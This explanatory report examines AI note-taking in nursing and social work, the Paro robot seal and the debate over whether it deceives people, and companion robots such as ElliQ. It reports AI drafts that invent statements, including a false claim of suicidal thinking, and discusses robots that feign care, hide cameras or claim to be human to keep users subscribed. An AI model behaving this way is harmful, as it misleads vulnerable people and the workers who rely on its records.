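Clinic doctors write one note per appointment, whereas a nurse in a care home makes many short entries between other tasks. In *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026), observers timed 52 registered nurses in 14 German homes through a whole morning shift. About eight weeks after the homes had introduced the speech assistant, voize, they timed the 44 nurses who were still taking part again. Documentation took 54 minutes before and 39 minutes after.

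The nurses themselves thought they had saved 31 minutes. They had also overestimated how long documentation took to begin with. Schwabe and colleagues cite research estimating it at about 30% of working time, but 54 minutes is only 11% of an eight-hour shift. Paperwork may seem to take longer than it does because it keeps interrupting other work, and the nurses did report fewer interruptions once they used voize. Their overall job satisfaction didn't change.

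The company that sells voize employed the lead author and all the observers, and the study had no comparison group. The quality of the notes is also in doubt. Nurses' ratings of their documentation's completeness fell from 3.27 to 2.83 on a five-point scale. The drop could be due to chance, given how many questions the researchers tested, but nobody audited the notes to check.

Time spent reviewing entries rose from 49 to 88 seconds a shift. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ronquillo (2026) takes this as a sign that work is moving from writing to checking, with unknown effects on how many errors nurses catch. But 88 seconds is very little for a whole morning's entries, unless the nurses mostly checked as they dictated and the observers counted that as documentation. Only nurses with three years' training could take part, so the study can't show whether care assistants would save time.

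### Invented statements in council records

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body where Parker is an associate director, studied how social workers use these tools. It held 39 interviews with social workers and managers across 17 councils in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation. Oliver Bruff, the Institute's researcher, told the CELCIS webinar that most interviewees saved time. Some halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there.

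Even the most enthusiastic users had seen errors. One social worker's draft included a claim that a person had shown signs of suicidal thinking, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. She removed the claim before the draft reached the council's system. Other drafts got people's names wrong, or described the weather and the family's pets instead of how the parents' arguments were distressing their child. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

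A false statement about suicide in a note could lead to an intrusive intervention, and deleting it could look suspicious to anyone who later saw both versions. Less striking errors may do more harm overall because they are harder to spot. If a note omits the parents' arguments, for example, the next social worker may not know to ask about them.

Some people checked their drafts line by line and saved no time. Others read them through in about two minutes and pasted them in. None of the social workers thought that errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records, which suggests that some of them were missing errors when they checked their own drafts.

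No one knows how often this happens, because councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save. The Wisconsin team did assess quality, using a language model to grade nearly 8,000 notes. Accuracy averaged 4.44 out of five, and only 12 notes contained stigmatising language. These results are reassuring about the typical clinic note, but an average can hide a small number of dangerous ones. Handwritten notes may contain errors too. Parker suggests that, with responsible use, AI notes may be as good as an overstretched social worker's own, or better.

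### Who answers for an error

At present, councils and software companies both rely on the social worker to check each AI draft, and she usually accepts this as part of her professional duty. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Institute's warning that she could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes in the notes.

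It is fair to hold a nurse or social worker responsible for a false statement she would have noticed by reading the draft. But she can't check for everything. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. Each note might look reasonable on its own, and the pattern would appear only if someone compared hundreds. The company can also change the software at any time. Afshar and Baumann warn that a tool may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2, so a worker who has learned which mistakes to expect may be looking for the wrong ones.

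A council that buys an AI note-taking tool should be responsible for testing it and for giving staff time to check its notes. The company that supplies the tool should be responsible for faults that no individual user could detect. If a manager has filled the time saved with more visits, it would be unfair to discipline a worker for reading the notes too quickly.

People also need to be able to find errors later. Beam deletes Morgan's transcripts within 90 days, which protects privacy, but afterwards nobody can compare a disputed note with what people said. This matters because, as Morgan points out, adults who were in care as children come back and ask to see their files. Showing people the note while the transcript still exists would give them a chance to correct the note. Bruff wants decision-makers, including courts, to be able to tell more easily which records AI helped write.

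### Where the saved minutes went

The studies measured time saved much more carefully than they measured what people did with it.

| Setting | Time saved | What is known about its use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin clinics (Afshar and Baumann) | 21 minutes a day | Possibly less work in the evenings |
| Several US health systems (Mass General Brigham) | 13 minutes per eight hours of appointments | About half an extra patient visit a week |
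| German care homes (Schwabe and colleagues) | 15 minutes a morning shift | Not measured |
| UK councils (the Institute's interviews) | From nothing to half of writing time | Shorter working days, more contact with children, checking |
| Dumfries and Galloway pilot (CELCIS) | Up to nine hours a week | Not yet measured |

The extra visits in the American study probably took up only part of the time saved. A clinician with four eight-hour days of appointments a week would save about 54 minutes, and half an extra 30-minute visit would take up 15 of them.

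Most of the British social workers told the Institute that they could choose how to use the time they saved. One had begun sending children messages about things like their day at school, beyond the contact the law requires. Some were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. Many of the hours they no longer worked had been unpaid, though a council might still see them as time lost to the service. If a tool saved Morgan's children's staff nine hours a week, they could stop working unpaid overtime without spending any more time with children. That would still be a good result, because exhausted social workers leave. The nine-hour figure comes from a pilot in an adult protection team, and only about 300 of the 1,100 staff the council trained use the tool regularly.

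Morgan said from the start that he wouldn't use the tool to cut costs. He also said some other areas had seen the saved time as a chance to give social workers more cases. A team leader told the Institute that targets could bring larger caseloads in future. Hospitals are making similar calculations. HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing* describes a case study that extrapolated a saving of 36.3 minutes per 12-hour nursing shift and called the result "economically actionable".

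At Wisconsin, part of the gain went to the health system's budget. The system used to pay remote human scribes to write notes for 250 clinicians. It now pays them to do this for 35 and spends $4.4 million less on scribes. Clinicians who lose a human scribe may have more work. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in one emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human one.

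AI note-taking has so far saved too little time in care homes to justify cutting staff. Japan's exception for homes with sensors and digital records lets a home with 60 residents cut 80 hours of staff time a week. If each of its 20 care workers did five shifts a week and saved 15 minutes per shift, as the German nurses did, the home would save 25 hours. That time would come a few minutes at a time, between tasks. A nurse might use it to sit with a resident or take a break she usually misses, but a manager couldn't easily use it to reduce the hours on the rota.

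### Writing as a way of thinking

A social worker who writes her own note has to decide what mattered in the visit. While writing, she may realise that a boy's account of his weekend didn't match his mother's. If AI has already drafted the note, she can approve it without noticing the mismatch. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* raises this concern about doctors, warning that AI scribes may erode their skills and deprive them of chances to learn clinical reasoning.

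A recording also misses anything nobody mentions, such as an empty fridge, a smell of urine or a daughter who looks at her father before she answers. The worker has to add these details herself, and a fluent draft may make it harder to notice that they are missing.

But many notes involve little reflection. Morgan says his own notes became shorter and less detailed as he gained experience and had less time. A worker typing up five visits late in the evening is mostly trying to finish. His staff and the Institute's interviewees reported feeling more present in conversations once they stopped taking notes. A social worker watching the boy's face may notice the contradiction while she can still ask about it. Morgan also accepts that people will sometimes take as long to revise a draft as they would have taken to write the note.

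Dictation leaves more of the thinking to the worker than recording does, because the worker has to choose what to report. The German nurses and the social workers who talk to their phones in the car still compose an account, though they don't type it. Software can also prompt a person to think. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* describes a tool that nursing supervisors in Singapore use to dictate reports on safety incidents. If they leave out an important element, the draft shows a gap for them to fill.

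As a simple precaution, social workers could write or dictate a few sentences of their own judgement before opening the AI's draft. This would use up some of the time saved. New staff probably need this precaution most because they are still learning what to look for. They could also write some notes without the AI.

### Consent to being recorded

Morgan's staff ask before they record in people's homes, and offer to switch the phone off partway through if someone becomes unhappy with it. Few people refuse. At Wisconsin, patients declined only 22 times (99.92% agreed). But a family under investigation may think refusing will count against them. In Morgan's experience, the refusals have come from parents and carers, and he suspects children go along with recording because the social worker has power over them. Some children in the Institute's study were uncomfortable with a recording device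 because the police had recorded them in interviews.

Adults can be in a similar position. Social workers told the Institute that asking for consent felt pointless in a crisis, and that they wouldn't record someone with paranoia or schizophrenia because the device would distress them. They were also unsure what meaningful consent involves when a person has trouble understanding what the tool does. Morgan's council doesn't ask for consent to record planning meetings in its offices. It tells people that it is recording, and its legal ground for doing so is that it is carrying out a public task.

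Meers and colleagues tested what makes people accept the tools by giving carers in England one of three descriptions of a care assessment. The social worker either took notes by hand, used AI and checked the summary, or used AI with no mention of a check. Ratings dropped sharply on almost every measure when the description didn't mention a check. When the social worker checked the summary, carers rated the AI version above handwritten notes for transparency and for gathering enough information to reach a fair decision, but below them for privacy and for treating someone as a person rather than a case.

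Most of the carers were cautiously in favour, provided someone checked the notes and people had a clear chance to consent. The minority who opposed any use of AI in social care tended to be older. The carers were imagining an assessment, which is a fairly formal conversation. People may feel differently about a phone recording them while someone washes them, or while they describe being hit by a relative.

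Staff have little reason to record audio during intimate care. A care worker can dictate a two-sentence note afterwards, so nobody has to hear a recording of the resident crying or asking for the toilet. She should do it out of earshot because, as Ronquillo points out, dictating at the bedside or in a corridor creates its own privacy problems. After a distressing disclosure, a social worker could do the same unless the person wants an exact record of their words. Some people will want one if they have already had to tell the story several times.

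It also has to be easy for the worker to accept a refusal. If her employer has set her caseload assuming that AI will write every note, she has to spend an evening typing each time someone refuses, which gives her a reason to talk people out of refusing.

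## Paro, the robot seal, and the charge of deception

AI note-taking leaves the conversation to people, but Paro, the robotic seal that Sakura's staff ended up rationing, is meant to comfort people directly. Its critics say it can do that only by fooling them. To judge this charge, we need to know what Paro offers that a soft toy doesn't, and whether people have to think it is alive to enjoy it.

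### What Paro senses and does

Paro is 57 cm long and weighs 2.55 kg, about as much as a small newborn baby. Takanori Shibata invented it at AIST, the institute whose engineers Wright studied. Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, explain that its sensors detect sound and whether someone is stroking, hitting or holding it. It can blink and move its flippers, but it can't crawl. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, add that it learns names and kind words, and that its gestures and cries gradually become more affectionate. The US Food and Drug Administration classes Paro as a medical device.

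Much of this behaviour invites people to look after the seal. It cries for attention and responds to stroking, so the resident is the one giving care. It also whirs slightly and needs recharging, which are signs that it is a machine.

### The same seal, switched off

A Paro session gives a resident a visitor, something soft to hold and a robot, so a study that compares sessions with no sessions can't show which of these helped. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that could separate the effect of the robotic functions from the rest. The researchers recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes and randomly assigned the homes to three groups. In nine homes, residents had Paro for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten others, residents had the same sessions with Paro's robotic functions turned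 off. The remaining nine homes continued their usual care.

A research assistant gave the resident the seal with a scripted introduction and let them do what they liked with it. The researchers filmed residents before and during some of the sessions, then measured how long the residents looked at the seal, talked to it or showed various emotions. Care staff separately rated how agitated each resident had been over the previous two weeks.

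The table shows effect sizes after ten weeks. An effect size compares the difference between two groups with the spread of individual scores. The researchers count 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

| Outcome | Paro compared with usual care | Paro compared with the switched-off seal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking at the seal | – | More (0.61) |
| Talking to it | – | More (0.29) |
| Using it to engage with other people | – | No clear difference |
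| Pleasure | More (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Neutral expression | Less (0.18) | No clear difference |
| Agitation on film | Less (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Anger, anxiety or sadness | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The robotics made residents look at the seal and talk to it more, but didn't clearly make them happier or calmer than a toy would have. They seemed happier at first. In week one, residents' pleasure scores rose by 6.2 points during a session with Paro and by only 0.7 with the switched-off seal. By week ten the rises were 2.7 and 1.5, and the difference could easily have been chance. The extra looking lasted much better than the extra pleasure. That has some value in homes where the films mostly showed people sitting, lying down, asleep or walking about aimlessly, but watching the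 seal closely doesn't mean residents were comforted by it.

The trial doesn't prove that the robotics add no pleasure, because its margin of error includes a benefit larger than the one Paro showed over usual care. Part of Paro's advantage over usual care might also come from the friendly visit, since residents receiving usual care were filmed without anyone greeting them and handing them something.

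Residents with Paro also showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks one and five. The films suggested that this came from a few people, who weren't angry with the seal itself but were upset because it had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or someone had taken it away. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Paro's benefits had gone. The only significant difference then was that residents who had been given the switched-off seal showed less pleasure than those in usual care. This may be chance, but we'd also expect it if they missed the seal.

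Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy is a reasonable choice where money is short. They also conclude that homes should use Paro when staff are busy elsewhere, but never to replace time with staff. They did not measure whether residents thought the seal was alive.

### Groups, and the newest trial

Paro may help more when people share it. Sharkey and Wood describe a study by Kidd, Taggart and Turkle in which 23 residents of two nursing homes interacted more with each other when the seal was on than when it was off or absent. In the Australian trial, each resident had the seal alone, which could explain why it didn't help them engage with others. In another trial, with 40 residents of a retirement home, loneliness fell among those who joined Paro sessions compared with those who went on bus trips or did bingo or crafts. Residents also touched and talked to Paro more than they did the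 home's dog. But an activities organiser led the Paro sessions, so the benefits can't be attributed to the seal alone.

Inoue and colleagues tested Paro with little staff involvement in six Japanese group homes for people with dementia. A care worker put Paro on a table in the day room for an hour, said "Please play with PARO", and stepped in only to help people reach it or to stop someone from monopolising it. Some homes did this once a week and others three times. After a month, staff in the homes with three weekly sessions found residents' symptoms less of a burden, but the difference in symptom severity fell just short of statistical significance.

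This is weak evidence of a benefit to residents. The trial had no group without Paro, and the pandemic ended it with 85 residents instead of the planned 147. Residents in the three-session homes also had milder symptoms from the start. The staff who rated the residents presumably knew how often Paro was used, and Shibata co-wrote the paper.

Reviews disagree about who benefits most from Paro. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* cites a review in which Paro appeared to help people with advanced dementia more. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a ten-week programme in which people with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more. It also describes nurse-led groups in which people with severe dementia kept a stable quality of life and took fewer psychiatric drugs. Perhaps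 people with milder dementia can enjoy the seal by themselves, while those with severe dementia need someone to help them. If people with milder dementia benefit, that counts against the idea that Paro works only on those who can't tell what it is.

### The argument from false belief

*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that robot companionship doesn't truly benefit people even when it makes them happy, because a robot can imitate friendship and concern but can't have them. On this view, a resident who feels that a robot cares for her is mistaken, consciously or not. The paper also argues that most people want to be loved, not just to believe that they are.

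Sparrow and Sparrow support this last step with a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose a machine could give you a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to enter it, even though they would feel happier inside, because they want their friends and achievements to be real. On this view, a resident who enjoys a robot's apparent affection feels better but isn't better off. Sparrow and Sparrow even think she is harmed, because someone who is wrong about the world can't act effectively to get what she wants. Anyone who gives her the robot to produce that feeling is also manipulating her, which is disrespectful even if the aim is her happiness.

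Tom and Ruth are two invented residents. Tom knows that Paro is a machine, likes having it on his lap, and wonders aloud how the flippers work. Ruth believes Paro is a baby seal. She tells it about her children and worries that nobody has fed it.

The argument hardly applies to Tom. Sparrow and Sparrow accept, in a footnote, that someone might enjoy a robot without being deluded about it, but they compare this to having an interesting view from the window and doubt it would do much lasting good. The pleasure faded in the Australian trial, which fits their doubt. Still, a man who spends most of the day in one chair has good reason to want a view, and nobody wrongs him by providing it.

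Sparrow and Sparrow have people like Ruth in mind, but their argument undermines only part of what she gets from Paro. It assumes that her comfort comes from feeling loved. Paro mostly behaves as if it needs looking after, so she may instead enjoy feeling needed. The belief that Paro needs her is also false, and Sparrow and Sparrow could restate their argument to cover it. But she also likes the seal's warmth and weight and the chance to talk about her children, and she isn't mistaken about those.

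Nozick's machine also replaces a whole life, whereas Paro takes up an hour. Ruth loses no real affection to the seal if her daughter still visits. But if her daughter comes less often because her mother "has the seal now", Ruth does lose some, and she is worse off however content she looks. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagines a future in which robots provide all the care for very old people, and calls it a dystopia because welfare has objective elements besides happiness. That seems right about such a future, but it is a much better argument against replacing people with Paro than against having a seal in the day room.

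### Play

One reply to Sparrow and Sparrow is that people can treat something as alive without believing that it is, as when they plead with cars or swear at computers. Sharkey, who has written a good deal about the risks of care robots, watched a man with dementia enjoy Paro and talk about pets he had owned. The man also told Paro, "whoever made you was very clever".

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares such technology to stage magic. The designer and the user create the illusion together, as a magician does with an audience willing to be amazed. In a related reply, Damiano and Dumouchel argue that a whimper or a tilted head moves people before they form any belief about what is going on inside the robot.

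The switched-off seal gives these replies some support. It didn't respond to anyone, yet residents' expressions were less often neutral with it than under usual care. But people can mistake even a motionless toy for something alive. Some care homes give people with dementia baby dolls to hold, and many come to believe the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some have been ready to give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

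Tom is playing, and so was the man who admired Paro's maker. Ruth isn't, because nobody can play a game without knowing that it is one. Many real residents are probably somewhere between Tom and Ruth. A woman may call Paro a robot at lunch and tuck it up in a blanket at four, so asking her once what she thinks it is won't establish what she believes at other times.

For Ruth, the better reply is that her pleasure is real. Sparrow and Sparrow don't deny this, and they agree that it is better for people to be happy, other things being equal. But they think other things usually aren't equal, partly because false beliefs get in the way of what people want. So it makes sense to ask what Ruth does differently because she thinks the seal is alive. If she saves it half her dinner or won't go out in case it wakes up, the belief is doing her some harm. If she strokes it for an hour and then goes cheerfully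 to tea, it is hard to say which of her wishes the belief has frustrated.

But she may once have had a wish about this. Some people would hate to end up cuddling a robot they took for an animal, and others wouldn't mind. Berridge's planning tool for people in the early stages of dementia covers companion robots, so families can find out what the person wants while they can still say.

### Deception that nobody intends

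In 2017, Sorell and Draper offered another defence of Paro, arguing that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. Paro's makers didn't set out to convince anyone that it was a real seal, and it can comfort people who know that it isn't, so on this account it deceives nobody.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) reply in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that we should judge deception by whether someone ends up with a false belief. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it looks like an inedible species, although no butterfly planned this. Some people with dementia take baby dolls for real babies, though the makers didn't mean to fool them. Likewise, a resident who thinks a robot loves her is deceived, whatever its designers intended. Designers who could have foreseen this bear some responsibility for any harm that follows.

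This is partly a dispute about the word "deception". If deception must be intentional, we can say instead that Paro gave Ruth a false belief that its makers could have predicted, but her position is the same. Intention matters more when we decide whom to blame. The makers may not be to blame, while a care worker who tells Ruth that the seal has missed her is. Paro's European distributors seem to have anticipated this, since Sharkey and Wood report that buyers must take training that instructs them to call it a "seal robot" and never to present it as a real animal.

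Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its likely effects on the person and on society, and don't think it is always wrong. A robot that seems to care might lead someone to neglect other people, worry about the robot, or tell it things she wouldn't want passed on. Her family might visit less because they think she has company. People might also overrate what a robot understands and put it in charge of someone, though they are unlikely to give Paro that role.

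By this test, Tom's sessions with Paro are harmless. The result for Ruth depends on what staff can observe, such as whether she eats, sleeps, talks to people and copes when the seal goes away. Ito at Sakura would have failed on the last of these, because she wouldn't eat or sleep without the seal. The test is more useful to a care home than Sparrow and Sparrow's argument because its result can differ from one resident to another.

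But deception can be wrong even when it does no harm. Suppose a care worker persuades Tom, as a joke, that Paro is a real seal after all. He isn't upset and forgets about it by that evening, but she has still made a fool of him, and he would have been right to object. Sparrow and Sparrow's point about respect explains this better than counting harms does.

Sharkey and Sharkey would ban robots for vulnerable people unless the manufacturer had convincing evidence that they improve wellbeing, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe. The Australian trial might be enough evidence to permit Paro as an occasional activity, but it would not support a claim that the robot is worth its higher price than a toy's, or that it can replace a visitor.

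The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has also proposed requiring robots to keep reminding people that they are machines. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment, and worry that it would spoil the comfort the robots give. Tom would find the reminders tedious, while Ruth might find them frightening or forget each one within a minute.

### What a robot can deceive people about

Danaher, a philosopher at Galway, sorts robot deception in *Robot Betrayal* by what the false signal is about. In external state deception, a robot misleads someone about the world, as when a diagnostic robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. In superficial state deception, it seems to have a feeling or ability that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability it has. His example is a robot that turns its eyes away, as if to give someone privacy, while a concealed camera keeps filming.

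Paro's cries belong to the second kind, which Danaher thinks usually isn't deception. He bases this on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. We can't look inside other people to check whether they love us, so we go by how they behave. If a robot behaved in every respect as a loving friend does, we would have the same grounds for treating its love as real, and it would be prejudice to demand a biological brain as well. He claims only that behaviour is the best evidence we have of feelings, not that feelings are nothing more than behaviour.

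Whether or not this argument works for a very sophisticated robot, it does little to defend Paro. Danaher requires the behaviour to be complete and consistent, and says that painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see. Paro can cry and wriggle, but it never eats, never goes anywhere and has to be plugged in. Anyone who checks will soon find that it doesn't behave like an animal with feelings. Danaher would call its affection incomplete rather than false, which may be fair to the designers. But his remedy for a wrong impression is to look at more of the robot's behaviour. Tom can do that, but Ruth has lost the ability to observe carefully, and the theory gives little protection to people in her position.

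We also know that engineers gave Paro a cry because crying makes people want to look after it. That fully explains the crying without any distress, and we know of no such explanation for our friends' cries. This ought to count as evidence that Paro isn't distressed, even if its lack of a brain and biology does not.

### The lies that carers tell

Danaher would hold robots to the same rules as people on deception about the world, but it isn't obvious what those rules are in dementia care.

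Suppose a woman with dementia asks when her husband, who died ten years ago, will be home. If the care worker tells her that he is dead, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, then ask again later that day. The worker could instead say that he is at work, or ask what he is like and let her talk about him. Carers used to be taught to correct people with dementia, but in the later stages this can cause distress and achieve nothing. Some carers also mislead people to get them washed or to stop them from wandering out at night.

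The philosopher Sissela Bok, whose book on lying Sharkey and Sharkey draw on, lists other lies that people tell to protect someone, including placebos and the false hope that doctors used to give the dying. Doctors now rarely give such false hope, so a kind lie isn't right just because it is common. Opinion on dolls is also divided. Some relatives and care staff find them demeaning, and one critic has called giving them to people deceit.

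Leaving Paro with Ruth is in some ways milder than telling the widow that her husband is at work. Nobody has to say anything false, and being wrong about a seal matters less than being wrong about whether your husband is alive. Someone who accepts the lie about the husband can't consistently object to the seal just because Ruth mistakes it for an animal.

In another way, the seal is harder to justify. The widow already believed that her husband was alive, and the care worker was trying to spare her the pain of the truth. Ruth had no beliefs about the seal until someone put it in her lap. The home caused her mistake, so it needs a better reason than kindness in an awkward moment. The care worker can also change what she says if the widow looks doubtful, whereas Paro keeps crying whatever Ruth believes about it.

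A good reason might be that Ruth is often agitated in the afternoons and the seal helps when music and company haven't. The home could try the seal switched off first, because a toy that doesn't cry gives her less reason to think it is hungry or in pain. This costs no more if the home already owns a Paro, and a simpler toy costs far less.

Staff can avoid most outright lies about Paro. If Ruth asks whether the seal has eaten, a care worker can say that it doesn't need anything, which is true and may settle her. If she asks directly whether it is alive, she is probably wondering, and deserves to hear that it is a robot. If the answer upsets her, the worker needn't keep repeating it. Staff should never use her belief that the seal is alive to manage her, for instance by saying that it will be sad if she doesn't take her tablets. Sorell and Draper think that deception in robotics is wrong when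 it manipulates someone in the deceiver's own interest, and staff benefit from a quieter shift even when the tablets are good for Ruth.

### LOVOT and hidden functions

LOVOT, a newer pet-like robot from Japan, is soft and has large eyes. It doesn't look like any real animal, so fewer people should mistake it for one. But it does more than Paro to win affection. *Heartstrings and Hardware*, by Abbasian and Ashar, describes how it feels warm, coos and follows people with its gaze.

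Low (2025), in *LOVOT*, tested the LOVOT robot for six weeks in a Singapore hospital with 11 patients, six of whom had dementia, and eight staff. Most of the responses were favourable, but 54% of participants felt that LOVOT wasn't a real pet. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes doctors and nurses, who surely all knew that they were holding a machine, so many participants must have taken the question to be about whether the robot felt like a pet. Still, it suggests that people can know what something is and also respond to it as a pet, as Tom's case would lead us to expect.

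*Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses* summarises a study in which most patients with dementia liked the robot LOVOT and communicated better with it, but showed no appreciable gain in social wellbeing. Some became emotionally overstimulated. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots* reports that robot sessions in Canadian care homes lasted five to 30 minutes, with help from relatives, students or staff. A helper can notice when someone has had enough, which the robot may fail to do. As with Paro, it is hard to know how much of any benefit comes from the helper.

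LOVOT has to observe people's faces to recognise their expressions. A resident may understand that the large-eyed LOVOT is a robot and still not realise that it gathers data about her. This would be Danaher's third kind of deception, which he considers the most serious and compares to betrayal. Tom knows that LOVOT is a machine, but he is no safer than Ruth, because he might still undress in front of it or tell it what he thinks of his son, as he would with a dog.

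Danaher suggests assessing any robot's signals by asking whose purposes they serve. He calls this the Cyrano question, after the play in which one man woos a woman through letters that another man signs. A pet robot's cooing serves a resident if it is meant to calm her, but serves a company if it is meant to keep her talking while the robot sends the company recordings. A chatbot that says it is human to keep someone subscribed also serves the company. A care home should find out what such a robot records, where the recordings go and whether the robot still works with those functions off before allowing it into bedrooms. The home should then tell the residents and their families, and keep the robot out of the room while someone is washing or dressing.

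## Talking companions for older people who live alone

In a care home, staff decide when to bring out the robot seal and when to put it away. Someone who lives alone has nobody to do that, and a talking companion sits on her kitchen table all day. Since 2022, New York State has given hundreds of older residents one such companion, ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics.

ElliQ has a small screen beside a white, faceless unit, about the size of a table lamp, that swivels and lights up when it speaks. It tells jokes, gives the news, plays games, makes video calls and reminds people to take their medicine. The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024), a reprint from the New York Times, quotes Dorothy Elicati, 84, whose husband of 65 years had died, as saying of ElliQ, "She makes me feel cared for." One day ElliQ told her that it thought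 they were friends now, and asked if it could call her Peanut. When she fell in her TV room and called out, ElliQ phoned a neighbour and then her daughter, according to Fortune (2023).

### When ElliQ speaks

Most voice assistants wait for a command, but ElliQ also starts conversations and suggests activities several times a day. According to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), an algorithm determines whether to speak and what to offer based on what a camera and microphone pick up, the time of day, the mood of what the person has been saying, and how she responded to earlier suggestions. The company tested ElliQ with about 200 people in California and Florida in 2018 and 2019, and used the results to adjust how often it speaks up.

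*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out that outsiders can't tell how ElliQ learns from its users, because the details are a trade secret.

A device that speaks first may be most useful to people who have stopped reaching out. Monica Perez, 66, had moved to a town where she had no close friends or family, and often spent weeks or months alone in her flat. She told the New York Times that she was becoming "more quiet, more withdrawn". She looked for a companion robot herself, but many people who are that withdrawn wouldn't, and they probably wouldn't start many conversations with a device either.

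Some users were surprised or annoyed when ElliQ spoke unprompted, and older people in other studies found such behaviour intrusive or patronising. Agreeing to have the device doesn't mean agreeing to every interruption, so a user should be able to silence it for an afternoon without asking anyone how.

### Who pays for it

By mid-2024 New York had given out roughly 900 ElliQ companion robots, at a cost of about $700,000 a year. Users pay nothing. Private customers pay a $250 enrolment fee and then $60 a month, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, so 900 private subscriptions would cost about $650,000 a year, excluding the enrolment fee.

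Other public funders have followed. Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI* reports that in March 2026 Washington became the first state to let Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pay for ElliQ. The coverage is for people who already receive long-term care services at home, according to Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026).

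### The 95% figure

The best-known evidence for ElliQ comes from *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023), a joint press release by the New York State Office for the Aging and the robot's manufacturer. The 95% is the share of users who said that ElliQ helped, although the title suggests that loneliness itself fell by that much. The figure doesn't distinguish users who felt slightly less lonely from those who felt much less lonely.

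The sample was 107 older New Yorkers who had had ElliQ for at least 30 days. Broadbent and colleagues, who include the company's chief executive, give more detail about an overlapping survey of 173 users in several American and Canadian programmes. In that survey, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. This doesn't show whether they were less lonely in general, since a person can enjoy the robot's company and still feel lonely at other times. In the same survey, 74% said that their quality of life was better or very much better, and 56% said that ElliQ helped them connect with other people.

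*The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on the company's blog, is more positive. It reports that ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9% of 173 respondents, who seem to be the same people as in the paper. The company probably counted weaker answers as well. Including people who answered "somewhat better" similarly raises the paper's figure for quality of life from 74% to 90%.

There are several reasons to think that even 80% is too high:

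- ElliQ itself asked the questions, and people may not want to disappoint a device that they think of as a friend.
- Only 173 of the 278 people approached answered, and they used ElliQ on more days than those who didn't. If none of the others felt less lonely, the share falls to about half.
- The survey left out anyone who gave up on the device within a month.

Neither survey had a control group. This matters for someone like Elicati, because grief often eases over the months with or without a robot. Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes none. Broadbent tells Demaitre that a randomised trial would be the next step.

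The surveys are decent evidence that many people who keep ElliQ like having it, but they can't show how much loneliness it relieves. In February 2026, *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026) still repeated, without qualification, the claim of a 95% reduction.

### Hyodol and the Chinese companion robots

Hyodol, a South Korean talking doll for older people, has had more modest results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study that sorted Hyodol users into three groups by how they engaged with it. Loneliness and depression scores fell in some groups, but not by enough to rule out chance.

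The same review describes a more encouraging study of another AI care robot. Thirty older people who lived alone had the robot for two months, and thirty others didn't. Changes in loneliness, isolation and depression differed significantly between the two groups, and people with the robot reported companionship, a restored routine and more confidence in what they could do. The sample was small, but the study had a comparison group, which New York's survey lacked.

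Chinese nursing homes also use companion robots, but with staff and other residents nearby. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes robots in a Shenzhen home that recite poetry, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess. One listens to a woman's story from her youth, then sums up how she felt and offers a few words of comfort. The home's vice president says the robots are increasingly important for "psychological counseling and daily companionship". Much of this happens in a shared room, where a chess game with a robot may also start a conversation between two residents.

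In *The Robot Helps, But It's Not the Same as Someone Staying*, Guatri visits a nursing home in Hangzhou, where a resident, Mr Huang, has a robot that reminds him to take his medicine and asks about his health. He says it makes him feel less lonely, but "it doesn't really see me". His son and grandchildren used to visit every week but now come two or three times a month because, he says, they are busy. The robot might make the longer gaps between visits easier for everyone to accept, though it didn't cause them.

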